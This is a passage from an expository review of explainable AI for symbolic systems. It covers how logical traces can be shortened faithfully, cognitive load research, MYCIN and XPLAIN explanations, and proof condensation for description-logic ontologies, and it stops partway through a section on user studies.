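# Symbolic Abstraction in Explainable AI: Faithful Logical Traces and Explanations People Can Use

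## Logical traces, abstraction and what makes an explanation usable

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) studies how to make the decisions of AI systems understandable to people. Part of the field concerns symbolic systems, programs that reason with explicit facts and rules. A symbolic system can print every fact and rule behind an answer, unlike a neural network, which computes with large numbers of learned weights. However, the printout is often too long or too detailed to help anyone. Symbolic abstraction shortens it by replacing a program, model or proof with one that uses fewer or broader terms and keeps stated properties of the original, but the shorter version can misstate what the system did.

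Researchers have worked on explanation since the expert systems of the last century, programs that imitated the judgement of specialists. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) writes that most of these researchers have relied on their own intuition about what a good explanation is. The paper surveys research in philosophy and psychology on how people explain things to each other.

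### A blocked library account

A fact is a statement that a system takes as given. A rule links conditions to a conclusion: if the conditions hold, the conclusion follows. A derivation is a chain of rules that leads from facts to an answer. Suppose that a library's computer refuses to lend to a member named Dana, and that its program has three rules:

- R1: If a member has an item on loan and the due date has passed, the item is overdue.
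- R2: If an adult member has an overdue book, the member owes €0.40 for each day since the due date.
- R3: If a member owes more than €10 and has no fee waiver, the library blocks the account.

The full record of the derivation looks like this:

1. Dana is an adult member (fact).
2. Dana has copy 4471, a book, on loan (fact).
3. Copy 4471 was due on 1 March (fact).
4. Today is 31 March (fact).
5. Copy 4471 is overdue (R1, from 2, 3 and 4).
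6. Dana owes €12.00 (R2, from 1 to 5).
7. Dana has no fee waiver (fact).
8. The library blocks Dana's account (R3, from 6 and 7).

A logical trace is a record of the rules and facts behind a conclusion. A trace of eight lines is manageable, but one from a program with hundreds of rules can fill pages.

A shorter version might read: "We have blocked your account because you owe €12 on a book that was due on 1 March. We block any account with a debt above €10 unless the member has a fee waiver." This version omits the copy number, today's date and the daily rate. Dana can see what happened without them, and can still work out that paying €2 would lift the block.

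An even shorter version reads: "We have blocked your account because you have an overdue book." This is misleading, even though Dana's overdue book did lead to the block. Dana will probably conclude that returning the book solves the problem, but it does not, because the €12 debt remains.

### Removal, clustering and faithfulness

There are two basic ways to shorten a trace. Removal leaves out a detail, as with the copy number above; some papers call it omission, projection or forgetting. Clustering merges several details into one broader term. If the library had separate rules for books, magazines and DVDs, all with the same daily fee, a single rule about "items" could replace them without loss.

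Suppose that overdue DVDs cost €1 a day. The merged rule "an overdue item costs €0.40 a day" is then false for DVDs. A vaguer rule, "an overdue item costs a daily fee", stays true, but nobody can derive Dana's €12 from it. Clustering can therefore fail by producing a false rule or by losing information that the conclusion needs. Work on answer set programs, which are sets of logical rules whose solutions a solver computes, formally defines both operations.

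A shortened explanation needs three separate checks. First, every step it states should be correct. Second, it should include every decisive detail, meaning any detail that would have changed the answer had it been different. The overdue-book version passes the first check but fails the second because it omits the size of the debt. Third, the explanation should hold for a stated range of inputs. "We block any account with a debt above €10" is right for Dana but wrong for a member with a waiver, so the words "unless a member has a fee waiver" mark the range. An explanation is faithful if, within such a range, it correctly states how the system reached its answer.

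In 2013, Todd Kulesza and colleagues tested a similar distinction with a recommendation system, varying the soundness of its explanations ("nothing but the truth") and their completeness ("the whole truth"). In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) report that the study found completeness important for building an accurate picture of the system. This is a reason not to cut too much from an explanation, though the study was small and qualitative.

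### Working memory and cognitive load

A faithful explanation can still be too hard to follow. The usual account of this difficulty is cognitive load theory, which the educational psychologist John Sweller and others have developed since the 1980s to guide the design of teaching materials.

The theory starts from working memory, where people hold and process what they are currently thinking about. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put its capacity at about seven units of information. Nelson Cowan later suggested about four (cited in *Advancing the study of solving linear equations with negative pronumerals*). A unit can be large if it is familiar. The letters CIAFBINSA are hard to remember one by one but easy to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design* (Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas, 2019) states that the limits effectively disappear for material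 that a person already has in long-term memory.

The theory distinguishes several kinds of load:

- **Intrinsic load** comes from the complexity of the material itself, given what the person already knows. It grows with the number of elements that a person must consider together because they depend on one another. In the library case, these include the debt, the €10 limit and the waiver.
- **Extraneous load** comes from the way someone presents the material. For Dana, the copy number and the rule labels add to it.
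- **Germane load** refers to the working memory that a person devotes to the intrinsic part of the task.

In 1998 Sweller and colleagues treated germane load as a third kind of load that replaced extraneous load when designers reduced it. Total load should then have stayed the same, but experiments showed that it fell. They now treat germane load as a shift of mental resources towards the task rather than a separate load. *Can students benefit from prompting during experimentation?*, a study of biology lessons, reports that more recent research supports a model with only intrinsic and extraneous load.

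From this point of view, several features of logical traces seem to make them harder to read. One is redundancy. In 1991 Paul Chandler and Sweller gave some learners a diagram of blood flow through the heart and lungs, and others the same diagram with text that repeated its content. The diagram alone worked better, because learners with both had to spend effort working out that the text matched the diagram. Readers have to do similar work when a trace derives the same fact twice. Deep nesting also takes effort to follow. To check line 8 of Dana's trace, a reader has to go back to line 6, then to line 5, then to lines 2 to 4, while remembering the original question. Repeated terms may also slow readers down, since someone looking for the rule that applies has to inspect every line that contains the term.

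What counts as extraneous depends on the reader. A librarian checking for a billing error, for example, would want the copy number and the daily rate. Techniques that help novices often stop helping experts or even hinder them, which researchers call the expertise reversal effect. Cognitive load theory is also about learning, and many of its classic experiments inferred load from how much people learned instead of measuring it. Applying the theory to people who check a machine's reasoning needs separate evidence.

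### Experiments on length, new concepts and repetition

Some of the first such evidence came from a group at Harvard University and Google Brain. Narayanan and colleagues published a first set of experiments in 2018, and *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) extended it. In both studies, participants used decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules, to answer questions about the food or medicine that would suit an imaginary alien. The aliens kept participants from relying on prior knowledge, and each question featured a new one. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand to control their form exactly.

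They varied the length of the explanation, the number of newly defined concepts and the number of times a condition appeared. For example, an explanation might define the alien as sad if it is the weekend and raining, then say that a sad alien wants vegetables and candy, or spices. Explanations could either name such a concept or write out its conditions wherever they mattered.

In the 2018 study, participants did one task, verification, in which they judged whether a recommendation agreed with the explanation. The researchers recruited 600 people online, 100 for each of six experiments, and kept the 452 who met their criteria, mainly success on practice questions. The 2019 study recruited 900 people and kept 367. It added a simulation task, in which people predicted a suitable recommendation, and a counterfactual task, in which they judged whether a change to the situation would alter the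 alien's satisfaction.

The table gives the estimated change in response time, in seconds, for correct answers.

| Change to the explanation | Narayanan and colleagues: recipes / medicine | Lage and colleagues: recipes / medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8 / +3.3 | +1.0 / +1.2 |
| One more term in each conclusion | +1.3 / +1.7 | +1.6 / +2.4 |
| One more new concept | +8.4 / +4.6 | +5.9 / +6.0 |
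| One more repetition of a condition | +2.4 / +2.1 | +0.9 / +1.9 |
| New concepts left unnamed | −15.3 / −11.8 | −7.9 / −13.0 |

New concepts increased response time the most in both studies. They added around 20 seconds across the full range that Lage and colleagues tested, while greater length added around 10. The effect of repetition was not statistically significant in 2019. Accuracy hardly changed in either study, possibly because the researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so any difficulty showed up as extra time. Counterfactual questions were harder than simulation whatever the explanation looked like.

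The researchers had expected named concepts to save readers time, but they slowed readers down, possibly because readers had to find two lines, the definition and the place that uses it, instead of one long line. Clustering could have the same drawback, since a broader term shortens the text but may add a definition to look up. However, the names in these puzzles were arbitrary. In one puzzle, "windy" stood for "checking the news or coughing". Most library users already know what "overdue" means, and Lage and colleagues left open whether familiarity would change the result. Their participants were also a selected group, since the analysis left out well over half of the recruits.

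Later work suggests that familiarity matters a great deal. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 1,250 people and 25 algorithms for ranking social media posts. Each participant saw a feed ranked by one algorithm, then predicted which of two new posts it would rank higher. People did best when the underlying concept came readily to mind, formed a single idea and matched their own use of it. If any of these conditions failed, predictions were close to chance. Participants could predict some rankings by large language models but not some based on simple word counts. These results favour clustering with terms that people already use. But participants saw only examples, so the experiment does not show how well a written explanation would have worked.

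### Contrastive questions and selected causes

Dana may also want to know something more specific than the trace is built to answer. People rarely ask just why something happened, Miller concludes from the research. They ask why it happened instead of something else that they had expected. Philosophers call the actual event the fact and the expected alternative the foil. Often the foil remains unspoken, and a different foil calls for a different answer:

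- Why is my account blocked when my brother, who also has an overdue book, can still borrow? Because you owe €12 and he owes €3.
- Why can I not borrow today, when I could last week? Because your debt passed €10 on 27 March.

A contrastive answer cites a difference between the fact and the foil and omits whatever they share, so the question determines what can be removed.

People also expect an explainer to select the relevant causes. Miller describes a story of a fatal car accident, only a few paragraphs long, whose causal chain contains over 20 events and 30 causes. Readers cite only a few of them, and tend to choose causes that are unusual, recent or intentional. For instance, faulty seals seem a better explanation of the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger than oxygen in the atmosphere, which was present at every launch. Miller therefore argues that showing someone a complete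 causal chain is not enough to explain an event.

Extra detail can also distort judgement. Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger asked people to predict a student's grades from the number of hours he studied each week, either 3 or 31. When they added irrelevant facts about him, the predictions became less extreme. The effect disappeared in a follow-up study in which participants were told the information had been selected at random, which suggests that people normally assume whatever they hear is relevant.

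*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) notes that the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben doubts that all explanation is contrastive, and holds that traditional theories could handle contrast anyway. Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber argue that people who are merely curious ask plain questions with no foil, and that answering these requires an unbroken causal chain. The more serious difficulty for designing explanations is that selection can conflict with faithfulness. Miller himself suggests that if the goal is to win trust, a simple and convincing explanation may serve better than a more likely one, and the overdue-book message might do well by that standard.

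### Measuring understanding, effort, confidence, trust and reliance

Whether a shortened explanation works depends on what researchers measure. They test understanding by asking people to predict the system's answer on new cases, check an answer or say what would change it. But a good score doesn't prove that the explanation is accurate. Popowski and colleagues point out that people predict much of what gravity does without knowing general relativity. Similarly, someone could predict a system's answers correctly from an explanation that misdescribes how it works.

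Researchers usually measure effort by response time or ratings of difficulty. Some questionnaires, such as those in *Development and Validation of Two Instruments*, are designed to separate the kinds of load. Response time is ambiguous because a slow answer may reflect either confusion or careful thought. Ratings may be influenced by pay. Lage and colleagues found that satisfaction largely followed speed, but their participants earned more per hour when they finished faster.

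Confidence is how sure people say they are of their own answers, and researchers can compare it with how often those answers are right. Trust is what people say or feel about the system, which researchers measure with questionnaires. Reliance is whether people follow the system's advice. It is most informative to measure when some of the advice is wrong, because following bad advice is a failure however much a person trusts the system.

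These measures often disagree. In clinical decision support, for example, Adrian Bussone and colleagues found in 2015 that overly detailed explanations raised trust but led to over-reliance, while short or absent ones prevented over-reliance but lowered trust. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2024 survey found user studies of XAI inconsistent on trust, understanding and task performance, and attributed this to differences in method. Even with identical methods, the measures would still sometimes disagree because they capture different things. A detailed explanation can reassure people who never check it, and a clear one can justifiably lower trust if it shows Dana that the library charged for a book that was already back on the shelf.

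## MYCIN: the first systems that showed their rules

Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections and antibiotics. They included explanation in the original design because they thought doctors would be more willing to accept advice if they could examine the reasoning behind it. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) summarised a study in which physicians said they strongly wanted such explanations, and wanted them to suit their own level of knowledge.

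### Chaining backwards through the rules

MYCIN stored medical knowledge as if-then rules. For example, if an organism is round and gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), Rule 009 concludes that it is probably *Neisseria*. This conclusion has a certainty factor of 0.8, which measures how strongly the conditions support it.

MYCIN chained backwards, starting from the question it had to answer and looking for rules that could settle it. If a rule had a condition that was still open, that condition became a new goal with rules of its own. The chain ended when MYCIN reached something only the doctor could supply, which it then asked for. In Dana's case, a backward-chaining program would start with whether to block the account, move on to how much she owes, then to whether the book is overdue, and finally look up the due date.

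MYCIN recorded all this in a history tree, as Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977) describe in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. Each node held a goal, the question or rules MYCIN had used to pursue it, and whether each rule had succeeded. If a rule had failed, the tree showed which condition was responsible. The program turned rules into English by filling in templates, which was practical because the rules consisted of only about 60 basic building blocks. The English therefore always followed the rule the program had used.

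### A short exchange

The doctor could respond to any question by typing WHY, which moved one step up the tree towards the main goal, while HOW moved down towards the evidence. In an example from Scott and colleagues, MYCIN has asked whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor wants to know why this matters.

1. The doctor types WHY. MYCIN answers that it is trying to determine the category of the organism. It has already established that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, Rule 037 gives strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria.
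2. The doctor types WHY again. MYCIN moves up a level and answers that it needs the category to identify the organism, using Rule 003.
3. The doctor types HOW 1.3 to ask about the claim on oxygen. MYCIN cites Rule 027, which gave 0.8 for growth with or without oxygen and 0.2 for growth only without it.
4. The doctor types HOW 1.1 to ask about the gram stain. MYCIN replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question.

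This already helps with a long trace, since the doctor sees one rule at a time and decides where to look next. MYCIN could also summarise its rules. When someone asked how it recognised *Pseudomonas*, it first listed the kinds of information that most of the relevant rules used, such as stain and shape, and then offered the individual rules.

However, MYCIN always translated WHY into a search for the rule that needed the information and the goal that rule served. A doctor who wanted to know why Rule 037 was medically sound could not find out by typing WHY again.

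### What the rules left out

William Clancey, who joined the project in 1975, ran into this problem when he tried to teach medical students MYCIN's rules through GUIDON, a tutoring program. The explanation facility helped students surprisingly little. Clancey (1983) concluded in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that the rules lacked three kinds of knowledge, which he called strategy, structure and support.

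Strategy is the plan for what to consider first. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, and the rules were numbered only by the order in which people had entered them. If it asked about alcoholism before steroids, the true explanation was often that the rule about alcoholism had a lower number. A student would expect a reason for the order, and a doctor would probably have had one.

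Structure is how concepts relate to each other. MYCIN's knowledge base did not state, for example, that *E. coli* is a bacterium. One rule about meningitis required that the patient be over 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition was there to avoid asking whether a child was an alcoholic, though it looked like medical evidence. MYCIN printed both conditions in the same form, so a student could not tell that they served different purposes.

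Support is the reason why a rule is valid. Clancey's best-known example is a rule about an antibiotic: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." It had bothered him for years. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls that he wrote an essay in April 1975 on why this simple rule was so hard to understand. The reasoning behind it runs as follows:

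1. A young child takes tetracycline.
2. The drug accumulates in the growing bones, through a chemical process called chelation.
3. The child's teeth become permanently discoloured.
4. This is an undesirable change to the body.
5. The doctor should therefore not prescribe the drug.

The rule contains only the first and last steps of the reasoning. MYCIN could truthfully report that it had ruled out tetracycline because the patient was six, and the report would include everything the program had used. It still would not explain the decision to anyone who did not already know that tetracycline can stain children's developing teeth.

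The experts reasonably left out the middle steps. These steps are the same for every child, so checking them would not help a program that only has to reach the right answer. When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules they followed, the physicians very often could not.

But the missing steps matter in unusual cases. Clancey points out that the infection might kill a young patient, whereas tetracycline will not. A doctor who knows that the rule against tetracycline protects the child's teeth can decide to break it, but someone who has only the rule cannot tell whether it prevents stained teeth or something fatal.

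### Explaining by adding broader concepts

According to Clancey, an explanation can stop once it reaches something familiar. The account of tetracycline could continue indefinitely, into the chemistry of chelation and beyond, but most readers are satisfied to learn that the drug discolours teeth, because they already know why people dislike black teeth.

The familiar idea is often a broader one. Another MYCIN rule goes straight from a low white blood cell count to three species of bacteria. To explain it, Clancey adds that a low count is a form of weakened immunity, which leaves a patient open to bacteria that normally live in the body, and that the three species are of this kind. The explanation is longer than the rule and uses more general terms, yet it is easier to understand. Besides saving space, broader terms can connect a rule to something the reader already knows.

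Clancey also wrote a program that did this for MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules on bacterial meningitis. It removed conditions that only set the context or prevented pointless questions, which left a single condition in the vast majority of rules. It then restated that condition as a step in the usual course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. When the condition was alcoholism, the program explained that organisms from the mouth and throat can get into the lungs, and that the patient is more susceptible to infection. Readers had to supply the remaining steps from what they knew about the body.

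This was a demonstration, and Clancey did not measure whether students learned more from it. He also noted that an explanation can help people without being true. Medical students had long used the explanation that "bacteria eat glucose" to remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis. Biologists had discredited that account, but it still worked as a memory aid.

### Too long, or missing the reason

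A trace may be unhelpful because it buries the answer to the reader's question in too much detail, or because it does not contain the answer at all. With enough time and patience, a reader could find the answer in the first case but not in the second.

Dana's trace has both problems. The copy number is clutter, and removing it helps. But however the library edits the trace, Dana can't learn from it why accounts are blocked at €10 and not at €20. The limit may reflect the price of a typical book, or somebody may have picked a round number. The rationale for the rule has to come from outside the trace, and the same applies to modern tools that trace rules.

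Removal and clustering can shorten an overlong trace and so reduce the extraneous cognitive load of reading it, but they cannot restore a reason that nobody recorded. Missing reasons also limit what faithfulness can achieve, since a faithful explanation may repeat a rule that makes no sense to the reader or is medically wrong.

A rationale needs a separate check that it is true and that it is the actual basis for the rule. If a programmer attaches a paragraph of medical background to each rule, someone may later change the rule without updating the paragraph. William Swartout, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, looked for a way to avoid this.

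### XPLAIN: keeping the reasons while writing the program

Swartout worked on a program that advised doctors on digitalis, a heart drug whose helpful dose is close to a poisonous one. The program lowered the dose for patients who were likely to be especially sensitive to the drug. It could also print the steps it had taken, but the printout was not very helpful. For a patient with myxedema, a thyroid disorder, it reported that the program had added the condition to one list, removed it from another, set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67 and added the condition to a third list. Three of these steps were record-keeping, and the factor of reduction was only a hint that the program was lowering the dose.

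In 1979 Swartout had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud. The program could explain how it calculated things but not why it did them, because its programmers had used the medical reasons when they wrote the code but had not put them into it. Swartout compares this to baking a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

Swartout's (1983) solution in *XPLAIN* was to have a computer write the advisory program and record how it did so. XPLAIN started with two bodies of knowledge. The domain model held medical facts, for example that low potassium and digitalis both make abnormal heart rhythms more likely. The domain principles held general methods, one of which was roughly to reduce the dose if the patient has a finding that can cause the same danger as the drug.

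XPLAIN then broke the goal "administer digitalis" into smaller goals until it reached simple operations such as multiplication. For the goal of anticipating toxicity, it searched the domain model for findings that fitted the principle. It found low potassium, high calcium and damaged heart muscle, and wrote a check for each. The record of these steps formed a tree that linked every piece of code to the facts and principles behind it.

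When XPLAIN's program asked for the patient's potassium level and the doctor typed "why?", it could now give a medical answer. It explained that it reduces the digitalis dose when potassium is low because low potassium and digitalis both increase the risk of a dangerous heart rhythm. If the doctor then asked the same about calcium, the program gave a shorter answer that pointed out the similarity to potassium and left out the links it had already explained.

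XPLAIN also dealt with excessive length, using both kinds of abstraction:

- For removal, developers marked steps that were only of interest to programmers, and explanations for doctors skipped them. Someone maintaining the program could switch them back on. Developers marked a step once, in the general method, and every piece of code that XPLAIN generated from it inherited the mark.
- For clustering, XPLAIN could explain the principle instead of the code. It then described a single rule about "a finding" and listed the three findings that it covered, where a description of the code repeated nearly the same sentence three times.

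Having to supply reasons exposed a mistake in the old program, which treated myxedema as making patients more sensitive to digitalis. Swartout tried to derive this from the domain principle and found that it did not fit. The medical literature showed that myxedema slows the removal of the drug through the kidneys, so the drug builds up in the body. A faithful trace of the old program would still have shown the wrong reason for adjusting the dose.

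This approach required someone to write down the medical facts and principles in a form that XPLAIN could use. XPLAIN had recreated major portions of the old advisor, but not all of it. Developers still had to decide which details suited which audience. Swartout did not test whether doctors understood the new explanations better, although the examples strongly suggest that they were more informative.

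Swartout also suggested that a future system could tell "white lies" by explaining a simpler version of the program first and correcting the explanation afterwards. The latest advisor reduced the dose gradually as potassium fell, while an earlier, simpler version made a fixed cut below a threshold. A reader who stopped before the correction would have an easy explanation of a program no longer in use.

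### An experiment with auditors

After MYCIN, designers came to take it for granted that such systems should explain themselves, according to *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-Based System Explanations*. There was little evidence on whether explanations changed what users thought of the advice. Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems*, tested this with 20 practising auditors. In a laboratory, the auditors evaluated the conclusions of a simulated expert system that performed auditing tasks. The system offered three types of explanation:

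- a trace of the reasoning that led to the conclusion
- a justification, which gives the grounds for the reasoning
- an account of the strategy, or overall plan for solving the problem

The explanations made the system's advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications did the most to change their attitudes. This supports Clancey and Swartout's view that people want the reason behind a rule as well as the rule. The dissertation *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation* similarly found that justifications affected most of what participants thought of a system, even how easy they found it to use. It also found that having to press a single key to see an explanation could influence whether people looked at it, which is a drawback for commands like WHY.

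Twenty people is a small sample, though, and people can accept advice without understanding it. Ye and Johnson expected their results to apply to other fields where people make judgements that have serious consequences and are hard to check. In those fields, a convincing justification for bad advice could do real harm.

More recent evidence on acceptance is less encouraging. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants welcomed explanations of an AI system's recommendations, and four of them linked the explanations to higher trust and greater willingness to follow the advice. But the explanations did not significantly change how often people accepted recommendations or how confident they were in their decisions. Eye tracking showed that participants looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were supposed to judge. The researchers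 concluded that the explanation reassured people instead of giving them evidence to evaluate. Three participants did not notice the explanations at all, and two thought they contained too much text.

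## Ontology reasoners: shortening proofs for people

An ontology is a set of statements, called axioms, that define a subject's terms and relate them to each other. Developers often write ontologies in description logics, which are formal languages limited enough that a program called a reasoner can reliably work out what follows from the axioms. A conclusion that follows is called an entailment.

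Unlike MYCIN, which explained its advice to doctors, ontology reasoners often explain entailments to the ontology's own developers, who want to know which axiom led to a conclusion they did not intend.

### Why grass is an animal

The computer scientist Borgwardt, in *Concise Justifications Versus Detailed Proofs for Description Logic Entailments*, gives an example with six axioms:

- A1: Every cow is a mammal.
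- A2: Every cow has four legs.
- A3: Every mammal is an animal.
- A4: Cows are exactly the things that eat only grass.
- A5: Anything that eats something is an animal.
- A6: Grass is not an animal.

These axioms imply that grass is an animal, despite A6. The most popular way to explain such a result is a justification, a smallest set of axioms from which the conclusion follows, without the steps in between. Here it consists of A1, A3, A4 and A5. This is a great help in a real ontology, which may have tens of thousands of axioms. But the reader still has to work out how four axioms about cows and eating turn grass into an animal. A full proof supplies the steps:

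1. Every cow is a mammal (A1).
2. Every mammal is an animal (A3).
3. Every cow is an animal (from 1 and 2).
4. Cows are exactly the things that eat only grass (A4).
5. Anything that eats only grass is an animal (from 3 and 4).
6. Anything that eats nothing is an animal (from 5).
7. Anything that eats something is an animal (A5).
8. Everything is an animal (from 6 and 7).
9. Grass is an animal (from 8).

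Line 6 is the surprising one. In logic, something that eats nothing counts as eating only grass, because it eats nothing other than grass. Under A4, a rock is therefore a cow. The developer presumably meant that cows eat only grass, not that everything that eats only grass is a cow.

Most readers know that cows are animals, so a condensed proof can start there and merge some of the later steps:

1. Every cow is an animal (already known).
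2. Cows are exactly the things that eat only grass (A4).
3. Anything that eats nothing is therefore an animal.
4. Anything that eats something is an animal (A5).
5. So everything is an animal, including grass.

This is one line longer than the justification, but it still contains the strange step and leads the reader to the faulty axiom. In *Finding Good Proofs for Description Logic Entailments Using Recursive Quality Measures*, Alrabbaa, Baader and colleagues (2021) call justifications a "radical abstraction technique" because they reduce the whole proof to one step.

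### Adding lemmas to a justification

That single step is sometimes too large. In *Computing Explanations for Entailments in Description Logic Based Ontologies*, Horridge, Parsia and Sattler report a user study with justifications for over 100 entailments from published ontologies. A wide range of people could not understand about 20% of the justifications. The short paper does not give the number of participants or describe how their understanding was tested, so the figure is only a rough guide.

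Horridge and colleagues describe two remedies. One removes the parts of an axiom that the conclusion does not need, which produces a "laconic" justification. If A1 and A2 were a single axiom, "every cow is a mammal with four legs", the laconic version would omit "with four legs".

The other remedy is to add lemmas, which are intermediate conclusions. A program estimates how hard a justification is to understand. If it is too hard, the program replaces some of the axioms with one statement that follows from them. In the grass example, "anything that eats nothing is an animal" could replace A1, A3 and A4, leaving only the lemma and A5, which make the conclusion easy to see. The three replaced axioms become the justification for the lemma. A reader who doubts the lemma can check them, and the program can break up this justification in the same way.

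The difficulty estimate depends on features such as how many different logical constructs the axioms use. Later user studies compared it with the number of errors people made. Borgwardt applied it to 1,573 reasoning tasks, each with a justification and computer-generated proofs. When he weighted the tasks by how often they occurred in real ontologies, proofs from the ELK reasoner had about twice as many statements as the justifications. Their average step was about half as complex as the justification, which makes most of the reasoning easier to follow, but the hardest step was typically about as complex as the whole justification.

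### Forgetting one term at a time

ELK can produce proofs from the rules it applies, but it only handles fairly simple description logics. For more expressive ones, Alrabbaa, Baader and colleagues (2020), in *Finding Small Proofs for Description Logic Entailments*, build proofs by forgetting. Forgetting a term means rewriting the axioms without it while preserving every consequence that does not use it. Planning researchers also use forgetting to tailor explanations of plans to a user.

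The method relies on the fact that the axioms usually contain more terms than the conclusion. Suppose that every dairy cow is a cow, every cow eats grass, and anything that eats something is an animal. To prove that every dairy cow is an animal, the program has to get rid of "grass", "cow" and "eats":

1. It forgets "grass". "Every cow eats grass" becomes "every cow eats something".
2. It forgets "cow". What remains of the first two axioms is "every dairy cow eats something".
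3. It forgets "eats". The result is "every dairy cow is an animal".

The program then works backwards from the conclusion and finds a justification for each statement among the earlier ones. It also merges steps where this does not increase the number of premises. For example, "every dairy cow eats something" follows directly from the first two axioms, so the proof can leave out "every cow eats something".

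The order of forgetting affects how many steps the proof needs. If the program forgets "eats" first, it gets "every cow is an animal" and needs only one more step. But forgetting a relation like "eats" early can hide any reasoning about the things it relates, so the program normally leaves most relations until late.

The method treats the reasoner as a black box and constructs these proofs after it has answered, so they are valid but don't trace what the reasoner did. By the definition of faithfulness used for MYCIN, this would be a serious flaw. It matters less to someone repairing an ontology, because the mistake is in the axioms, and a valid proof identifies axioms that lead to the conclusion.

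### Finding the smallest or shallowest proof

A conclusion often has many proofs, and a program can search for the best one by some measure. The simplest measure is size, the number of statements. Another is depth, the number of steps in the longest chain from an axiom to the conclusion. The full proof about grass has size 9 and depth 5.

To minimise size, the program can give each axiom a score of 1, and each derived statement a score of 1 plus the sum of its premises' scores. "Every cow is an animal" scores 3, for example, because it depends on two axioms. The program works upwards from the lowest-scoring statements and keeps the lowest-scoring way to derive each one, much as a route planner finds the shortest path. To minimise depth, it gives each derived statement a score of 1 plus the largest of its premises' depths.

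This is fast as long as the proof is a tree, in which a statement used twice appears twice. If the proof can reuse a statement without counting it again, the program has to track what it has already counted, and finding the smallest proof becomes NP-complete, meaning no fast general method is known. But when Alrabbaa and colleagues tried both approaches on the 1,573 tasks, they always got equivalent proofs.

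Which measure to minimise depends on how someone reads the proof. *The Shape of EL Proofs*, by Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues (2025), links size to the time it takes to read the whole proof, which a newcomer to the ontology may have to do. Depth matters more to a developer who follows only the most suspicious branch. Cutwidth is the largest number of intermediate statements a reader has to remember at once when reading from top to bottom. Of the three measures, it relates most closely to the limits of working memory. The paper also shows that three standard sets of inference rules can give substantially different proofs of the same simple entailment, so the choice of rules affects how a proof reads even before anyone shortens it.

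### Evee and Evonne

Two tools make these methods available to developers. Evee adds proofs to Protégé, a popular ontology editor. Evonne is a web application that displays proofs as diagrams users can fold and unfold.

Evee offers forgetting-based proofs and more detailed ones that show the reasoning behind each forgetting step. In *On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies*, Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues (2022) report that the detailed proofs were 90% larger on average, while their average step was only 10% less complex. The researchers also interviewed 10 people who often worked with description logics. In one comparison, six found the forgetting-based proof easier to understand, one preferred the detailed proof and three saw no difference. In another, seven found the steps of a proof from ELK easier than those of a forgetting-based proof optimised for size. The participants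 disagreed about whether a large proof with simple steps is easier than a small one with intricate steps. Some agreed that it is, but only up to a certain length, and others disagreed because a short proof gives a better overview.

Evonne can also adapt a proof to its reader. Users list the terms they know, and the program hides the proof of any statement that contains only those terms. In *Evonne*, Alrabbaa, Baader and colleagues (2022) tested this on 2,000 entailments from SNOMED CT, a large medical ontology. They used existing vocabularies for groups such as general practitioners as the known terms. The proof became smaller in 770 cases. In 91 of these, it shrank to the conclusion alone, because the conclusion contained only known terms. In the other 679, the condensed proofs averaged between 68% and 93% of their original size, depending on the vocabulary.

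The 91 cases point to a weakness, because a user can know the words in a statement without knowing why it follows. Someone who lists "grass" and "animal" as known terms would get no explanation of why grass is an animal. For debugging, it would be safer to let users mark whole statements as known.

Hiding steps is also based on the assumption that people who know the subject need fewer of them. Alrabbaa and colleagues called for an evaluation with users, and a later experiment tested this assumption.

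### Long and short proofs

The first in a series of eight user studies, now known as Study I, tested which proofs people find easiest. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues, 2020) describes how 16 university students with basic knowledge of logic each worked through four proofs of odd medical conclusions, such as that an amputation of a finger is also an amputation of the hand. Two were formal proofs, shown as tree-shaped diagrams in logical notation, and two were texts. Each format had one long and one short proof.

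The researchers wrote the short versions by leaving out trivial steps and merging others. One example concludes that cell cultures cannot exist, because the axioms require them to contain atoms but also to contain only cells. The long text twice includes the statement that anything that is both an atom and a cell is an atom and a cell, which the short text omits.

The students rated short proofs as easier than long ones in both formats. At the end, they ranked the four versions from 1 (very easy) to 4 (very difficult). The median rank was 1.5 for short formal proofs, 2 for short texts, 2 for long formal proofs and 3.5 for long texts. Both short versions were ranked significantly easier than the long text, but the difference between the two formal versions was not significant. Experience with logic did not change which version people found easier.

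One student did prefer text, saying, "Texts add more redundancy and this redundancy helps with connecting." This single opinion conflicts with the usual advice from cognitive load theory to cut repetition.

Study I measured how easy the proofs seemed. A logic expert watched recordings to check that the students understood the proofs, but the study had no objective test of performance.

### Trees, texts and a test of reasoning ability

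*In the Head of the Beholder* reports Study I and three online studies from the following years. Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues expected people with different levels of logical ability to do better with different kinds of proof.

The aim of Study II was to find a way to measure that ability. The 101 participants took a short standard reasoning test, and their scores explained 30% of the variation in how well they did on logic tasks. The test was more objective than asking people to rate their own experience.

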